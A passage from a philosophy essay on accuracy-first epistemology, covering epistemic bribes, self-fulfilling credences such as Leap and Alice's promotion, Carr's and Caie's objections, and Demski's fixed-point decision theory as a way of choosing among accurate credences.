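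Joyce and Weatherson give a simpler example of a bribe they can't rule out. Ankita has a credence of 0.9 in one statement and 0.5 in another, and both match the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second statement becomes certain to be true, and she can be certain of it. They offer no reply, though they doubt that it is even possible to accept such an offer, and they point out that the feeling that she mustn't accept it is weaker than in Emily's case. The feeling does seem weaker, but an accuracy-first theory needs to explain why a small departure from the evidence would be any more acceptable than a large one.

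The philosopher Selim Berker goes further and holds that a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs is irrelevant to its rationality. This would rule out all bribes, but Joyce and Weatherson think it would rule out too much. Suppose Bojan has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. One of these is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for an average squared error of 0.26. Moving both to 0.5 lowers the average to 0.25, whether or not it rains. That looks like a good argument for the move, even though the move, like a bribe, makes one belief less accurate to improve the accuracy of the pair.

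### What Emily would have to believe

Both replies assume that Emily could believe there is no child on the grass without changing her other beliefs. In the 2022 post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, Schwarz asks what else she would believe. Her beliefs would be inconsistent if she still believed both that she seems to see a child and that her eyes are working.

Perhaps Emily also becomes certain that she has no experience of seeing a child. Her beliefs are then consistent with each other but conflict badly with what is in front of her, and Schwarz thinks this conflict makes her irrational. Alternatively, she believes she has the experience but attributes it to a hallucinogenic drug. That removes the conflict, but she has no reason to think she has taken such a drug, and if she remembers accepting the bribe, she remembers why she came to believe she had taken one.

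Schwarz compares Emily with a man in an example by David Christensen. The man meets an expert on fish at a party and has a device that will find a disagreement between them and replace his belief with the expert's. Suppose he would lose a few true beliefs along with the false one and gain many more true ones. Using the device seems acceptable, though he would be trading some beliefs for others, just as Emily does. Using it doesn't change the truth about fish, whereas the truth about the summerhouse children depends on what Emily believes. Greaves, Konek and Levinstein all treat that dependence as central, but Schwarz doesn't think it matters. He thinks the important difference is that a belief about whether one's senses are reliable supports many others, while a belief about the colour of a fish doesn't.

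If he is right, Konek and Levinstein's remedy doesn't address the real problem, because the mismatch would be just as bad if the children's behaviour had nothing to do with Emily. But his explanation covers fewer cases than theirs. Charlie's colleague could be guilty of something she had merely read about, and the imps could demand that Emily deny a fact about fish. In such cases, no experience would contradict the new belief, and little else would depend on it. Schwarz's reasoning suggests such a bribe might be acceptable. Konek and Levinstein would call the resulting state irrational however trivial the subject, because another state would still fit Emily's evidence better.

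### The cost to arguments from accuracy

Even if one of these replies works for the imps case, it may undermine the reason for appealing to accuracy. Carr argues this in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, using a case much like Leap. Your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before hearing this, your credence in success *given* that information was 0.5.

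The standard rule for learning from evidence, *conditionalization*, sets your new credence to your old credence conditional on the evidence, which here is 0.5. But as in Leap, moving from 0.5 to one of the extremes raises both causal and evidential expected accuracy. Philosophers had offered proofs that conditionalization always maximizes expected accuracy, but Carr explains that those proofs use "expected accuracy" for a different quantity, which ignores how a credence affects its own accuracy.

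If accuracy-first epistemologists use the ordinary quantity, which measures how close to the truth a person can expect to get, they lose conditionalization and other norms they had hoped to justify. If they use the other quantity, they keep those norms but can't use it to explain why anyone should obey them, because it doesn't measure how well someone is pursuing the truth. Carr prefers to keep the norms and accept that their defenders owe a new explanation. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also argue that writers on the subject have treated two different projects as one.

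Konek and Levinstein respond to an earlier version of Carr's worry with an analogy about birthday presents. If you want your gift to match your partner's desires, you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want them. The match would be better than if you tried to work out what she wants, but this is the wrong way to achieve it. They say that a person can likewise aim at accuracy in the right way, by fitting beliefs to the world, without aiming at whatever would make those beliefs most accurate.

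The analogy is persuasive about presents, but anyone who uses it grants much of what Carr says, because the value of matching doesn't give a reason to prefer one way of getting a match over the other. In the handstand case, Konek and Levinstein's test permits every credence, so it doesn't single out 0.5, the one that conditionalization requires. An argument for conditionalization needs another basis, such as the requirement to stick to one's earlier conditional opinions.

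### When incoherence is more accurate

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that pursuing accuracy can even require credences that break the laws of probability. His example uses a sentence about someone's credence in that same sentence. Konek and Levinstein describe a variant of Promotion that has the same structure and is easier to follow. Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence in being promoted is below 1/2, and certain not to if it is 1/2 or more.

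If her credences in being promoted and in *not* being promoted are coherent, they add up to 1, and the best she can do is give each of them 1/2. Her boss then doesn't promote her, and her total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she instead keeps 1/2 for being promoted but gives 1 to not being promoted, the boss acts as before, because he responds only to the first credence. Her total error falls to 0.25, although her credences now add up to 1.5.

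This raises a fundamental issue for the accuracy programme. One of its best-known results, published by Joyce in 1998, is that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world. The proof holds the world fixed while comparing the two sets, but Alice can't hold it fixed because her credences affect whether she is promoted. She now has credence 1/2 that she will be promoted and 1 that she won't. Credences of 0 and 1 would be perfectly accurate in the actual world, but if she adopted them, the boss would promote her.

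Carr draws the opposite conclusion from Caie's. If a rule that rewards credences for their effects recommends incoherence, then it isn't a rule of rationality. Incoherence also leaves Alice with reason to change her credences. With credences of 1/2 and 1, she can work out that she won't be promoted, so her evidence supports 0 rather than 1/2, even though her total error is lower than before.

Every credence in this case, coherent or not, fails Konek and Levinstein's test. They accept that Alice can't be rational and say the fault lies with the world. They compare her to Betsy, who must choose between two buttons that detect her preferences. Whichever button she prefers will deposit $50, and the other will deposit $100. If she has no preference, one will deposit $10 and the other nothing. So Betsy always either prefers a button she knows is worse or fails to prefer one she knows is better.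 If practical rationality can be unattainable, they see no reason why epistemic rationality can't be too. The comparison is fair, but it will only reassure someone who already accepts that rationality can demand the impossible.

### Several fixed points, or none

A person's own simple actions can have the same structure. Suppose that whether someone snaps her fingers at noon depends on her current credence that she will.

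- If she snaps them exactly when her credence is below 1/2, no credence is a fixed point. This is Alice's problem again.
- If she snaps them exactly when her credence is 1/2 or more, there are two fixed points, 0 and 1.
- If she snaps them with a probability equal to her credence, every credence is a fixed point, as in Leap.

The case with two fixed points is the least strange of these. People usually believe that they will do what they intend to do, and some philosophers think the belief is part of the intention. Someone deciding whether to snap her fingers can therefore settle on "I will" or "I won't", and whichever she settles on will be correct. She chooses between them based on what she wants, not on evidence about herself.

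Abram Demski's *fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, generalizes this idea. The agent starts with a function that gives the probability of each event for every set of credences the agent might have. The epistemic requirement is that the agent adopt a fixed point of this function, which is a set of credences that would be accurate once adopted. If there are several fixed points, the instrumental requirement is that it adopt the one with the highest expected utility.

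In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and every credence about whether he will reach the other side is available to him. Since he wants to reach it, FixDT recommends being certain that he will. If he cared only about accuracy, a credence of 0 would do equally well. Accuracy-first theories recommend both extremes and can't explain why he should prefer one of them. Konek and Levinstein's test also permits every credence in between. FixDT accepts the same states as their test, then uses practical interests to choose among them.

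An agent's interests have no influence when there is only one fixed point. If Alice badly wants the promotion in the original case, being certain that she won't get it would guarantee it, since her chance is 1 − x. FixDT still gives her a credence of 1/2, because that certainty would be false. Emily's evidence fixes her credence about the child on the grass at 1, which leaves 1/2 for each of the others, so she can't take the bribe. Likewise, an agent whose evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain can't collect Omega's $100 for being certain of it.

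One might object that FixDT lets Bob believe something because he would like it to be true. In an example of Berker's, a patient will recover if she believes she will, although 80% of people with her illness don't recover. Berker thinks she isn't epistemically required to believe that she will recover. This is consistent with FixDT, on which she chooses that belief over an equally accurate gloomy one because she wants to live. Unlike in ordinary wishful thinking, her belief will be true. But she has to know that her belief has this effect, and a person who overestimated the power of her own confidence could talk herself into a serious mistake.

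FixDT gives no recommendation when there is no fixed point. Sometimes a fixed point is missing only because the case is described with too sharp a cutoff. If Alice's boss can't read her confidence perfectly, her chance of promotion might fall in a straight line from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. A credence of 0.5 then gives her a chance of 0.5, which is a fixed point. She would have to hold her credence very steady, because at 0.501 her chance is already down to 0.45. Caie's sentence still has no fixed point, because its truth depends on the exact credence and not on anyone's imperfect reading of it, so FixDT gives the person who considers it no credence to adopt.
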